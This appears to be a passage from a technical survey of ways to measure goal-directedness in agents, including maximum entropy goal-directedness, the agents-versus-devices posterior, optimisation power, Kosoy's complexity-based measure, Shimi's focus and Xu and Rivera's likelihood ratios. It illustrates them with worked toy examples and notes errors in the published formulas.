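For example, suppose a mouse opens one of two chutes. The left one delivers cheese nine times in ten, and the right one once in ten. If cheese is worth +1 and no cheese is worth −1, opening the left chute is worth 0.8 on average and opening the right is worth −0.8.

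Because S screens off the decisions, P(t | s) is the same whatever the policy. Averaging U_S over the values of S that a policy brings about therefore gives the policy's expected utility under U_T, so E_π[U_S] = E_π[U_T] for every π. The two functions sort policies into the same groups by expected utility, and the most random policy in each group is the same. Every policy in the goal model for T is thus also in the goal model for S:

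Π_T ⊆ Π_S.

The theorem is that the best prediction from the larger set is at least as good as the best from the smaller one. The printed proof correctly states that the larger set contains the smaller one in its first sentence, but reverses this at the end of its second paragraph.

The final square alone fails the condition, because someone who knows only where the mouse ended up can still learn about the cheese from whether the mouse moved towards the smell. The final square and the cheese's location together meet the condition, so each score in the table's last column is at least as high as the score for cheese in the first column.

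MacDermott and colleagues conclude that evaluators don't have to look arbitrarily far into the future, because any agent with goals for next week will also show up as goal-directed when they measure it against tomorrow's variables. This result is useful, but it depends on two conditions. The decisions being measured must all come before tomorrow's variables, since a later decision can affect next week without going through them. The description of tomorrow must also include every route by which today's decisions affect next week. For example, the guarantee fails if the agent posts a letter today that will arrive in six days and the description of tomorrow omits that the letter is in the post.

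The theorem also limits what we can learn from MEG about time horizons. Shimi, Campolo and Collman's fourth test associated goal-directedness with pursuing goals over longer timescales. Under the theorem's condition, an agent that plans for next week scores at least as high for tomorrow as for next week. A high score for tomorrow therefore may not distinguish this agent from one that cares only about tomorrow.

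### Searching with gradients

For a large class of utility functions, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function as a neural network with weights θ. They use the known-utility algorithm but also update θ in each round. After forming the soft-optimal policy for the current θ and β, the algorithm computes the average gradient of the utility with respect to θ under the measured policy and subtracts the same average under the soft-optimal policy. It then adds this difference, multiplied by the step size, to θ and updates β as usual.

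The new update is easiest to follow if θ is a list with one number per square. The difference for a square is the number of visits the measured policy makes minus the number the soft-optimal policy makes. The algorithm raises the value of squares that the measured policy visits more often than the soft-optimal policy does, and lowers the value of those it visits less often.

The published pseudocode has two errors. It updates θ starting from the value of β, which is an obvious misprint. It also omits a factor of β from the derivative with respect to θ. If β is positive, the omission only changes the step size, but if β is negative, it moves θ in the wrong direction.

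Unlike the search over β alone, a search over the weights of a neural network can end at a local maximum, a goal that predicts better than similar goals but worse than some very different one. That goal still belongs to the class, so its score can't exceed the maximum over the class. The algorithm therefore returns a lower bound on that maximum. The bound is approximate if the observer estimates the action values or expected utilities by sampling.

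A high score shows that some goal in the class predicts the behaviour well, but a low score may only mean that the search failed to find one.

### The CliffWorld experiment

MacDermott and colleagues tested the search in CliffWorld, the 4 by 10 grid with a cliff along the top row. The agent receives +10 for each step in the goal square at the top right, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. With probability 0.3, the wind carries it an extra square up. The candidate goals were functions of the state, represented by a network with one hidden layer of 256 units.

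They adapted their algorithm from imitation, an open-source library for learning from demonstrations. In the tutorial *Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the library's developers recover a reward function from an expert's behaviour in a CliffWorld with seven columns. A reward that is linear in the coordinates can't fit the behaviour, and the resulting policy has an average return of 116, compared with the expert's 325. With a network of 256 hidden units, the policy matches the expert's 325, but the learned reward differs from the true one. It values squares just below the top row almost as highly as those in the top row. The wind soon blows the agent from those squares into the top row, so the two rewards lead to almost the same visits to each square.

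Gradient search can work well in this environment, but the goal it finds may not be the true one. Gleave and Toyer point out that some reward functions that fit the same demonstrations always imply the same optimal policy, while others imply different ones, perhaps differing only in states the demonstrator never visited. A high unknown-utility score is therefore evidence that some goal predicts the behaviour well, but the fitted network is weak evidence about which goal the system has.

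In the main experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by extending the goal region from one square to two, three and four, along the top row and the last column. For each size, they took an optimal policy and computed MEG for the unknown-utility class, as well as the known-utility scores given earlier. The unknown-utility result depends on the network's random starting weights, so they averaged it over several runs.

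| Squares in the goal region | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

Known-utility MEG roughly halves overall, despite rising by 2.1 at the last step, from three squares to four. Unknown-utility MEG stays between about 32 and 35, and it rises by 1.8 at the same step. Both may rise because the optimal policy for four squares is more distinctive than the one for three, but the published results don't show whether this is the reason.

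The two scores differ because the optimal policy uses only some of the goal region. Maps of where the agent spends its time show that it heads for the same few squares whether the region has one square or four. The policy therefore does just as well on a goal limited to the nearer squares as it does on the true reward. Fewer policies do well on the narrower goal, so doing well on it is stronger evidence of goal-directedness. The mouse that always took the same one of two good exits was a simpler example of this.

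We know which reward function produced the four-square policy because the experimenters chose it, yet a narrower goal predicts the policy better. Someone who took the best-fitting goal to be the system's purpose would wrongly conclude that it had been trained to reach only the nearer squares. That mistake is harmless for predicting what the agent will do on this grid. But if the nearer squares were blocked, an agent optimising the true reward would go to the remaining squares, while one optimising the narrow goal would have no reason to.

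The first row of the table shows why the search result is a lower bound. The true reward depends only on the agent's square, so a network of this size should be able to represent it closely, and the maximum over the class should be about 37.8 or more. The search averaged 34.3, so differences of two or three nats in the right-hand column don't mean much. The larger divergence from the left-hand column is reliable, because a better search could only widen it. In a second experiment, with ε-greedy policies, both scores fell towards 0 as the policies became more random.

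### Choosing the variables

If T is too small, the measurement can miss a real goal. Suppose a lamp warms one side of the corridor, chosen at random and independently of the cheese's location, and a mouse always goes to the warm side. The mouse's choices look random to an observer who records its final square and the cheese's side but not the lamp, so this observer gives the mouse a score of 0. An observer who records whether the mouse ends up warm gives it 0.69.

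Adding variables can't lower the maximum, because any function of the smaller set is also a function of the larger one, but high scores soon become easy to reach. Describing the variables more finely has a similar effect, and MacDermott and colleagues note that the score may depend on whether a variable has two values or many. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and ask how one could tell from behaviour whether the goal is to eat this particular cheese, to eat any cheese or to stave off hunger.

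A rich class also makes random moves look goal-directed when the observer has only a few recordings. Suppose she watches a coin-tossing mouse twice, once with the cheese on each side. Its true score is 0 for every T. If T records only whether the mouse reaches the cheese, her estimate is 0.69 nats per move when both moves are towards the cheese or both are away from it, which happens half the time. Otherwise it is 0. If T records the final square and the cheese's location, her estimate is always 0.69, because some goal fits any pair of moves. Choosing the best prediction after seeing the recordings biases the estimate upwards. This bias shrinks as recordings accumulate, but more slowly for richer classes. MacDermott and colleagues call the estimate from recorded runs unbiased, which would be true if the prediction were fixed in advance.

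MacDermott and colleagues advise reading MEG as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides. On that reading, a score means little without the list of variables. Even a high score needs some care, because the search selects a hypothesis after the behaviour has been observed.

The two-by-two block has 16 possible paths, and taking the clockwise one favours the goal of following exactly that path over random movement by 16 to 1. But any other path would have favoured its own matching goal just as strongly. An observer who gave all 16 goals equal weight beforehand would have predicted the clockwise path with probability 1/16, the same as under random movement, so for that observer the path is no evidence of a goal. With only two candidate goals, getting the cheese and avoiding it, the same correction halves the odds once, and twenty moves without a miss still favour a goal by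 about 500,000 to 1. MEG does not correct for the number of candidate goals, but a penalty on complicated utility functions would.

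## Comparing with simple programs instead of random actions

MEG compares a policy with random actions, but many systems, such as the clockwork mouse that always turns right, are neither random nor goal-directed. Several measures therefore use simple programs as the null policy. Under these measures, a system counts as having a goal only if the goal explains its behaviour more simply than those programs do.

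### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's stances into a calculation. An observer can describe any physical system as a device, by giving its input-output rule directly, or as an agent, by giving the function it optimises. She then has to ask which description is better.

Their informal examples show what "better" means here. Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, while Newtonian physics predicts the parabola directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network plays Go well even though it only reacts to the board and doesn't search ahead. Its mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights,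 while its goal takes a few words to state.

To get a probability, the observer first lists possible devices. Each device d is a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs y given inputs x. She gives each one a prior weight w_d and averages their predictions:

M_d(y | x) = Σ_d w_d d(y | x).

For agents, she lists utility functions. For each utility function u, she works out the best actions in the environment and assumes that the agent takes one of them with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. This ε-greedy model treats a disastrous mistake and a harmless one alike. Averaging over all values of ε from 0 to 1 gives a prediction π_u, and averaging over goals gives

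M_g(y | x) = Σ_u w_u π_u(y | x).

If the observer starts with even odds between the two kinds of explanation, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / ( M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x) ).

In the most general version, the devices are all the computable rules, and a rule whose program is ℓ bits long has weight 2^−ℓ. This weighting is called Solomonoff's prior. Orseau and colleagues suggest using it for utility functions as well, so that simpler goals count for more, but their experiments use only four goals and weight them equally.

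### A mouse that always turns right

We can try the method on two mice in the one-move corridor. Over ten trials, the cheese is on the right eight times and on the left twice. The clockwork mouse turns right every time, and the cheese-seeking mouse always turns towards the cheese.

With two actions, one of which is best, averaging over ε gives a simple formula. If a mouse takes the best action k times in n trials, the goal assigns its moves a probability of

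1 / ( (n + 1) C(n, k) ),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. A device with one rule for all trials has an unknown probability of turning right. Averaging over that probability gives the same formula, with k now counting right turns. A device with a separate rule for each side of the cheese gets the product of two such terms.

| Explanation | Clockwork mouse | Cheese-seeking mouse |
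|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1/1024 | 1/1024 |
| Goal: get the cheese | 1/495 | 1/11 |
| Goal: reach the right-hand square | 1/11 | 1/495 |
| Device: one rule for all trials | 1/11 | 1/495 |
| Device: one rule for each side | 1/27 | 1/27 |

If we compare the cheese goal only with a coin toss, the clockwork mouse's moves favor the cheese goal by about two to one. Including the one-rule device reverses that conclusion, because it predicts the moves 45 times better than the cheese goal does.

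However, the goal of reaching the right-hand square explains the mouse's turns exactly as well as the device does. Each right turn counts as a success under both explanations, so as long as the mouse keeps turning right, only the prior weights can separate "it turns right" from "it wants to be on the right".

For the cheese-seeking mouse, the cheese goal is favored over the best device by about 2.5 to one. The device has to learn separately what the mouse does when the cheese is on the left and when it is on the right, whereas the goal accounts for both. With the two goals weighted equally, and the two devices weighted equally, the posterior probability of being an agent is 0.70 for the cheese-seeking mouse and 0.42 for the clockwork mouse.

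The advantage of the goal grows with the variety of situations. Suppose the ten trials use ten different two-exit mazes, and the mouse always picks the exit with cheese. A device with a separate rule for each maze assigns these choices a probability of 1/1024, while the cheese goal still assigns 1/11, which is 93 times as much. The advantage is much larger for AlphaGo's network, which makes good moves in positions it has never encountered.

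This would change if the list of devices included "turn towards the stronger smell", a single rule that also assigns the cheese-seeker's moves a probability of 1/11. The cheese-seeker would then be in the same position as the thermostat.

### Six trajectories

Orseau and colleagues tested their method in a gridworld with walls and four coloured balloons. The system moves up, down, left or right, and the experimenter chooses its path. Each of the four candidate goals is to reach one of the balloons. A device's move depends only on its last move and what is in the cell ahead (a wall, nothing, or a balloon of one of the four colours). That makes 24 contexts, and a device has a rule for each.

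The gridworld version has no explicit penalty for long programs. Complexity still counts against the device mixture, because the mixture has to learn what the system does in each context. On the first visit to a context, the mixture gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4. A system that behaves consistently in a few contexts soon becomes predictable, while one that passes through many contexts keeps adding to the mixture's prediction loss.

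The table gives the total surprise of each mixture in nats, so lower is better. The odds follow from the difference.

| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Posterior for agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 | 290 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
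| Turns when it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 0.00 | 110 billion to 1 for device |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | 1.00 | 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 | 12 to 1 for device |

(For the wall-follower, the paper prints a log posterior that implies odds of only about 31 million to one. That doesn't match its own likelihoods, though the verdict is the same.)

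The roundabout route to the blue balloon took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, yet it is stronger evidence that the system is an agent than the direct route to the magenta balloon. This is because the roundabout route is longer and the blue balloon is harder to reach. The posterior therefore measures how sure the observer should be that a goal explains the behaviour better than a device does, and it is a poor measure of how well the system pursues the goal.

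The wall-follower's result is weaker than it looks because avoiding walls was not one of the four candidate goals. The paper rejects the description "it wants to avoid walls" because a simple reactive rule covers the behaviour. But the numbers only show that the rule fits better than the goal of reaching a balloon, which was an implausible goal for a wall-follower. The comparison would have been closer if wall avoidance had been a candidate.

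For the system that changed goals, the agent mixture allows the goal to switch at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). If the goal has to stay fixed, the path's surprise under the agent mixture rises from 30.30 to 92.14, and the odds favor a device by about a trillion to one. The same path can therefore be overwhelming evidence for an agent or for a device, depending on whether the goal model allows the goal to change.

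The random path shows what happens when neither explanation fits well. A uniform policy would have a surprise of 138.6 nats over 100 moves, which is lower than either mixture's, and would make the path about twenty times as likely as the device hypothesis does. Both mixtures include near-random behaviour, but they predict the path less well until the observed moves have shifted enough weight towards it. Since the observer assumes that everything is either an agent or a device, the method has to divide the probability between those two, and it gives the device 0.92. An observer who wants to recognise noise needs to include the uniform policy as a third hypothesis.

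### When planning comes free

If the list includes all computable devices, the odds for an agent can't rise above a fixed limit, however long the observer watches. A single program can read any utility function and compute what an agent with that goal would do. If this program is c bits long, then for every goal there is a device that behaves identically to the agent and whose description is only c bits longer. The device mixture therefore assigns the observed behavior at least 2^-c times the probability that the agent mixture assigns it, so the odds for an agent can't exceed 2^c.

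The size of this cap depends on the programming language. If the interpreter takes 20 bits, the odds can reach about a million to one. In a language with a built-in planning command, the interpreter might take 3 bits, and then the odds can never exceed eight to one, even for a system that outperforms every human at every task.

The evidence against a goal explanation is similarly limited. The contrived utility function that rewards a deterministic device for whatever it would do next takes a program only slightly longer than the device's own. Allowing for errors lowers the goal explanation's relative probability by a further factor of n + 1 after n moves, so its disadvantage grows only slowly.

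Orseau and colleagues recognise the interpreter problem and suggest the speed prior, which penalizes a program for its running time as well as its length. A device description that secretly plans is then penalized for the time its planning takes. But agent descriptions are not penalized for planning, so if any device can be redescribed as an agent, everything may now look like one. As a possible correction, they double the penalty on the goal's length, giving a goal of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ. A ten-bit goal then starts with a weight of about one in a million instead of one in a thousand. They offer this only as an example, and their argument gives no reason to prefer a factor of two to one and a half or three. The choice of factor would determine whether a borderline system is classified as an agent or a device.

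Even without an interpreter, the choice of language can decide close cases. Suppose the cheese is always on the right, so that "turn right" and "get the cheese" predict the same moves. If "turn right" takes 3 bits to write and "get the cheese" takes 8, the odds favor "turn right" by 32 to 1. A language designed around food rather than directions could reverse the lengths and the odds. More trials with the cheese on the right would not change the odds, so the observer has to move the cheese to tell the two explanations apart.

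### Optimisation power

An older approach ranks what happened against everything else that could have happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with a preference ordering over outcomes and finds the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached. Optimisation power is minus the logarithm of that share:

OP = −log₂ ( outcomes at least as good / all outcomes ).

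Optimisation is measured in bits. Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits. A mouse that chooses among four exits and finds the only cheese has exerted 2 bits, or 1 bit if two of the exits have cheese. If some outcomes are more likely than others without optimisation, the observer can weight them by those probabilities.

This score applies to a single outcome, so scoring a policy means averaging over the outcomes it produces. In the one-move corridor, getting the cheese scores 1 bit and missing it scores 0. A mouse that succeeds 80% of the time averages 0.8 bits. The coin-tosser averages 0.5 bits, whereas random behaviour scores zero under MEG. Yudkowsky also mentions a version for plans, which compares a plan's expected utility with that of every possible plan.

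The reference here is still a random selection, but Yudkowsky adds two conditions that bring in simple programs. One is that an observer who doesn't know the preferences has to count the bits needed to describe them against the bits of optimisation. Suppose 30 coin flips give a random-looking string. Crediting a mind that wanted exactly that string with 30 bits of optimisation also requires 30 bits to specify the string, so a description that includes the mind is no shorter than a list of the flips.

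The other condition is that no description that leaves out the goal is better. If a coin always comes up heads, "it wants to come up heads" adds nothing to "it always comes up heads". Describing a system as an optimiser is useful when the observer can't predict the intermediate steps but can still predict a narrow final result. For example, if she blocks the mouse's usual path, she may not know which detour it will take but can be confident that it will end up at the cheese. Yudkowsky accepts that this depends on the observer, since a sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain as moving parts without needing to mention what the person wants.

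A reader of the post rightly objected that an outcome can rank highly and still be evidence against an optimiser. Suppose we know that any optimiser at work would achieve at least 100 bits, and we see an outcome worth 10. Chance produces something at least that good only once in 1,024 tries, but an optimiser would have done far better, so the outcome is evidence against one. Ranking an outcome measures how surprising it would be without an optimiser. We also need to know how likely it would be with one, and Bayes' rule, as in the agent-or-device calculation, takes both into account.

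### Ranking policies by simplicity

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematics of AI alignment, ranks policies instead of outcomes and draws the competing policies from a distribution that can favour simple ones. The formula appears in Kosoy and Appel (2021), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which develops a theory of agents that are part of the universe they reason about. In simplified notation, the intelligence of a program G is

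g(G) = −log Pr_{π∼ξ} [ L(π) ≤ L(G*) ].

G* is the policy that the program follows. L is expected loss, which is negative utility averaged over a prior about what the world is like. ξ is the reference distribution, and the formula depends on how often a policy drawn from ξ does at least as well as G*. The definition allows any ξ, but Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to policies with shorter programs.

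The clockwork mouse's score depends heavily on the choice of ξ. With ten distinguishable situations and two moves in each, there are 1,024 deterministic policies. If ξ weights them equally, always turning right scores 10 bits for the goal of being on the right, because no other policy does as well. If ξ is instead a simplicity prior in which "always right" has a 3-bit program, at least one draw in eight does as well as the mouse, so the mouse scores at most 3 bits.

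A very simple policy can't get a high score, whatever goal the observer tries. The Kolmogorov complexity of a policy π, written K(π), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A simplicity prior gives π a probability of at least 2^−K(π). Since π does as well as itself, a policy drawn from the prior does at least as well as π with at least that probability, so π's score can't exceed K(π).

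The formula takes the loss function as given. To search for a goal as well, Kosoy charges for its complexity. On her definition, a policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is some utility function U and some prior ζ, representing the agent's beliefs, such that every policy π′ that does at least as well satisfies

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + g.

Here ζ₀ is Solomonoff's prior, and the relative entropy D measures how far the assumed beliefs depart from it. In words, anything that performs this well takes at least g more bits to describe than the goal and the beliefs do. Subtracting K(U) from the score adds the same penalty for the goal's complexity to the ranking formula.

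### What the penalty achieves

MacDermott and colleagues exclude trivial goals by keeping a system's actions out of the target variables. A complexity penalty instead allows every goal, but the penalty on contrived goals outweighs any benefit from using them.

If a robot makes 1,000 random twitches, its policy takes about 1,000 bits to describe, and so does the utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. The robot's own policy satisfies the condition on π′ only if g is about zero, so this contrived goal does not make the robot count as goal-directed. A constant utility function doesn't either, because although it is short to describe, every policy maximizes it, including the simplest one.

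*Goals and short descriptions* notes that most lookup tables are incompressible, whereas a policy produced by reinforcement learning can be described fairly briefly by its training algorithm and reward function. Fewer than one table in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more, so a policy that a goal compresses substantially is unusual. But compressibility isn't enough to make a policy goal-directed, since the policy "always right" compresses better than almost any other. A goal-directed policy should be much simpler than a lookup table, which rules out the random twitcher, and much more complicated than its goal, which rules out the clockwork mouse.

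The second requirement is hard to meet. In an environment with a short description, "search all the possibilities and take the best action for U" is a program only slightly longer than U itself. It does at least as well as any other policy, even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to run. This is the interpreter problem again, and it means that a Go program with an enormous network gets little credit for that network, because exhaustive search performs better and takes fewer lines to write.

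Kosoy addresses this by counting computation as well as program length. Her bounded version adds up the length of the program, the time and memory it uses when running, and the time and memory needed to prepare it, which would include training. It uses the logarithm of each time, so searching through 2^n possibilities adds about as much to the total as n bits of program length. Exhaustive search therefore no longer counts as simple. However, the observer has to choose a weight for each resource, and a policy's score depends on those weights.

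She also found that the unbounded version can be kept if the agent's assumed beliefs are Solomonoff's prior. No program can then compute the best policy, so a short exhaustive search can't find it. This makes high scores possible in principle, but only relative to beliefs that no actual system could fully hold.

### Languages and limits

Changing the programming language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, because a program in one language can run in another with an interpreter added. Kosoy's unbounded score has the same property, which is an advantage over some alternatives. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of intelligence averages an agent's performance over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Hibbard (2008) showed that this measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of universal Turing machine, which plays the role of the programming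 language. With some machines, even the top-scoring agent may repeat the same action forever, because its prior gives too much weight to a world in which any other action leads to permanent disaster.

The constant difference between languages can be ignored only when it is small compared with the score. If two reasonable languages can differ by 200 bits, the difference matters little for a score of 5,000 bits but could account for all of a score of 50. In examples small enough to check by hand, the score depends more on the choice of language than on the behaviour.

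Nobody can compute these scores exactly, either, because no procedure finds the shortest program for every object. Some short candidates run for a very long time, and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever finish. An observer can show that the mouse's score is low by finding a simple policy that does as well as the mouse, but to show that the score is high, she would have to rule out every short program that might do as well, including those still running. The bounded version avoids programs that never finish, but it still requires searching through far too many candidates for any realistic system.

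The gridworld calculation avoids these problems by working with a short list. Once the observer has solved the environment for each goal, the remaining computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals and the length of the path. But she has to choose the contexts and candidate goals herself, and leaving wall avoidance out of the goals shifted the wall-follower's result towards the device.

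## Comparing with policies optimised for other goals

Simple programs make a demanding null policy, but the goal models in these comparisons still use a formula for how something pursuing a goal would act. Another approach is to compare a policy with those that optimisation produces. On this view, a policy is goal-directed to the extent that it looks like the result of a search for a good way to achieve a given goal.

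### Distance from trained policies

AlphaZero, a later Go program from the same company, plays better than AlphaGo. In a match between the two, AlphaGo would keep losing, but it would be odd to conclude that it had stopped trying to win. Adam Shimi (2020), in *Focus*, used this example to separate how hard a system tries from how well it does, and proposed a measure of the former, which he called focus. A goal, for Shimi, is a set of states, and he computes a system's focus on it in four steps:

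1. Give a reward of 1 in the goal states and 0 in all others.
2. Collect the policies that reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, can produce with this reward. Unfinished policies from the middle of training count too.
3. Find the distance between the system's policy and this collection. For deterministic policies, the distance between two policies can be the number of states in which they choose different actions.
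4. Make focus inversely proportional to the distance.

Focus allows for incompetence because the collection includes partly trained policies. Suppose a mouse picks the wrong exit in two of ten mazes. Its distance from a fully trained cheese-seeking policy is 2. But a half-trained policy that hasn't yet learned those two mazes may make the same mistakes, so the mouse's distance from the collection may be 0.

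The difficulty is deciding how little training a policy can have and still belong to the collection. Training can start from any policy, so if none is required, every policy belongs and has maximal focus on every goal. Shimi suggested that, at a minimum, training must have updated its estimate of the value of every state, or of every action in every state, at least once.

Several people objected to this minimum in the comments. Rohin Shah imagined someone who likes sweet things and tries an unfamiliar fruit that turns out to be bitter. Every reference policy that meets the minimum already avoids the fruit, so tasting it lowers the person's focus even though the experiment was sensible. Joe Collman pointed out that a Go program that had visited every position would be extremely capable, so the minimum makes competence a requirement again. If the program uses a neural network, though, learning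 about one position changes its estimates for others, and the minimum then excludes too little.

Choosing the training methods is equally hard. Shah noted that "all possible" methods would include one that outputs a particular policy whenever it receives a particular goal, so every policy would have maximal focus. Restricting the list to a few standard methods avoids this, but he thought those methods produced policies that coped badly with new situations, which he regards as a key part of goal-directedness. Shimi came to doubt that reinforcement learning was the right way to construct the collection, though he still thought some version of focus would work.

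Counting the states in which two policies differ also gives every state the same importance. Michele Campolo's example is a chain of states in which an agent can either move one step forward or return to the start. Suppose one agent wants to visit state 500 as often as possible and another wants to visit state 501. Their policies differ only at state 500, where the first agent returns to the start and the second moves forward. In a chain of 1,000 states, each policy is therefore very close to the other agent's goal by this measure, even though the first agent never reaches state 501 if it begins at the start.

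Broad goals cause a related problem, because every policy has maximal focus on the goal that contains every state. Shimi wanted to give such trivial goals less weight. Collman worried about goals such as "fetch me bananas or beat me at chess", on which an agent that only cares about bananas could have maximal focus. He proposed measuring focus across many environments and taking the lowest value. Focus on a larger goal can be lower than focus on a smaller one inside it, although Shimi replied to Collman that it never is. If checkmate is one move away and the bananas are in another building, a fully trained policy for the combined goal takes the checkmate, unlike the agent that only cares about bananas. Collman's proposal therefore helps to separate the two goals if the environments vary enough.

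### How likely is optimisation to produce this policy?

Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, use a ratio of probabilities instead of a distance. They ask how much more likely we are to get a given policy by picking a goal at random and optimising for it than by picking a policy at random. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, a paper for a NeurIPS workshop, develop the idea and test it on larger systems. They use three ways of sampling policies:

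- Uniform policy sampling (UPS) picks a deterministic policy at random, giving each one the same probability.
- Uniform reward sampling (URS) draws a random reward function, with each reward uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and then picks a policy that is optimal for it.
- Uniform sparsity sampling (USS) works like URS but assigns random rewards to only some of the states or transitions, chosen at random, and leaves the rest at or near zero.

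A policy sampled from UPS always takes the same action in a given state, unlike the uniform policy, which picks a new action at random at every step.

The goal-directedness of a policy π is the ratio of its probabilities under two of these methods, for example

G(π) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS).

A ratio above 1 means that optimising for a random goal makes the policy more likely. The ratio depends on how many reward functions make the policy optimal, so being optimal for some reward function, as every deterministic policy is, isn't enough for a high score. MEG takes the score of the best-fitting goal, so enlarging the class of goals can't lower it. The likelihood ratio instead averages over goals, so it doesn't identify which goal the system has. The average ratio over all deterministic policies is 1, so the ratio can't be high for all of them.

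Calculating the ratio directly is rarely possible. With ten states and four actions there are about a million deterministic policies, and a tiny change in the rewards can change which one is optimal. Xu and Rivera therefore estimate the ratio with a classifier. Imagine tossing a coin and sampling a policy by URS if it lands heads and by UPS if it lands tails. Let p be the probability that the coin landed heads, given the policy. By Bayes' rule,

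p = P(π | URS) / ( P(π | URS) + P(π | UPS) ),

and rearranging gives

G(π) = p / (1 − p).

One can generate any number of labelled policies and train a classifier to predict the label. If the classifier is accurate and outputs 2/3 for some policy, that policy's ratio is 2.

The formula for p has the same form as Orseau and colleagues' probability that a system is an agent. It replaces their mixture of agents with policies optimised for random rewards, and their mixture of devices with random policies. Xu and Rivera describe UPS as a rough approximation to the mixture of devices, which they consider more elegant.

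Very high or low ratios are hard to estimate this way. A ratio of 99 corresponds to p = 0.99 and a ratio of 999 to p = 0.999, so a small error in the classifier's output can change the score tenfold. Xu and Rivera suggest using URS as an intermediate step. One classifier estimates the ratio of USS to URS, another the ratio of URS to UPS, and multiplying these ratios gives the ratio of USS to UPS.

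### Two rooms

We can compute the ratios exactly in a small enough world, such as one with two rooms, A and B, where an agent can stay or switch rooms at each step. There are four deterministic policies: "go to A" (stay in A, leave B), "go to B", "always stay" and "always switch". UPS gives each a probability of 1/4.

Suppose first that each room has its own reward. The best policy is then to go to the room with the higher reward and stay there. "Go to A and stay" and "go to B and stay" are each optimal half the time, so each has a ratio of (1/2)/(1/4) = 2. "Always stay" and "always switch" are optimal only if the rewards are exactly equal, which has probability 0.

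Now suppose that rewards are attached to transitions instead. Staying in A earns a, staying in B earns b, moving from A to B earns c, and moving back earns d. A discount γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward by γ for every step of delay. When γ is close to 1, the agent's total discounted reward depends mainly on its average reward per step once it has settled into a loop. That average is a if it stays in A, b if it stays in B, and (c + d)/2 if it moves back and forth.

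"Always switch" is optimal if (c + d)/2 is greater than both a and b. Rescaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 doesn't affect which policy is best. The probability that a and b are both below some number m is then m², so we need the expected square of the average of c and d. This equals the variance of the average plus the square of its mean:

1/24 + 1/4 = 7/24.

"Always switch" therefore has a ratio of (7/24)/(1/4), or 1.17. "Go to A" and "go to B" share the remaining 17/24 equally, so each has a ratio of 1.42. "Always stay" has a ratio of 0 in the limit, because it is optimal only when a and b are almost equal.

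Xu and Rivera use a discount of 0.9 in their smallest experiments. The table adds this discount and an extreme version of sparse reward, in which only one of the four transitions has a reward. When several policies are equally good, the calculation picks one of them at random.

| Policy | Rewards on rooms | Rewards on transitions, γ near 1 | Rewards on transitions, γ = 0.9 | One rewarded transition |
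|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A, or go to B (each) | 2 | 1.42 | 1.36 | 1 |
| Always switch | 0 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.5 |
| Always stay | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.5 |

"Always switch" is the same policy in every column, but optimising a random goal would never produce it in the first column, while in the second it is more likely to come from optimisation than from chance. This difference comes entirely from the prior over goals. Moving back and forth forever is never optimal if goals can only reward being in a particular state, but it sometimes is if they can reward moving from one particular state to another.

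John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, raised this issue in the comments on the post by Xu, Ngo and Soto. He was interested in long-term goals, which give no reward along the way. Under such a goal, moving from A to B implies that B is better, and moving from B to A implies that A is better, so he counted "always switch" as incoherent. One reply was that every policy is consistent with some assignment of values to states. Wentworth answered that this is true only if rewards can arrive at every step, and that such rewards reflect immediate payoffs rather than long-range planning. His test and the room-based prior agree about all four policies.

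The ratios also depend on the discount. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so with rewards on transitions the agent makes a separate choice in each room, and each choice is equally likely to go either way. All four policies then have a ratio of 1, so the measure can't distinguish between them.

Xu and Rivera suggest that a policy that is optimal for many reward functions tends to be retargetable, meaning one could redirect it towards other goals. But in the two-room world, the policy "Go to A" is optimal for half of all room rewards and still goes to A when B has the higher reward. One could retarget the procedure that computes the best policy for each reward function, but not the fixed policy it produces.

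### Sparse goals

Xu and Rivera introduced USS to favour simple goals. A reward function that assigns values to only a few states or transitions is easier to specify than one that assigns a value to each, so sparsity is a practical substitute for the complexity penalty that Kosoy uses. They also expect policies for sparse rewards to be far-sighted, since the agent may have to take many steps before it receives any reward.

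With rewards on rooms, sparsity makes no difference in the two-room world. If only A has a reward, the agent should go to A when the reward is positive and to B when it is negative. With rewards on transitions, sparsity makes "always switch" the most goal-directed policy, as the last column of the table shows. If only moving from A to B is rewarded, the agent has to keep returning to A to do it again.

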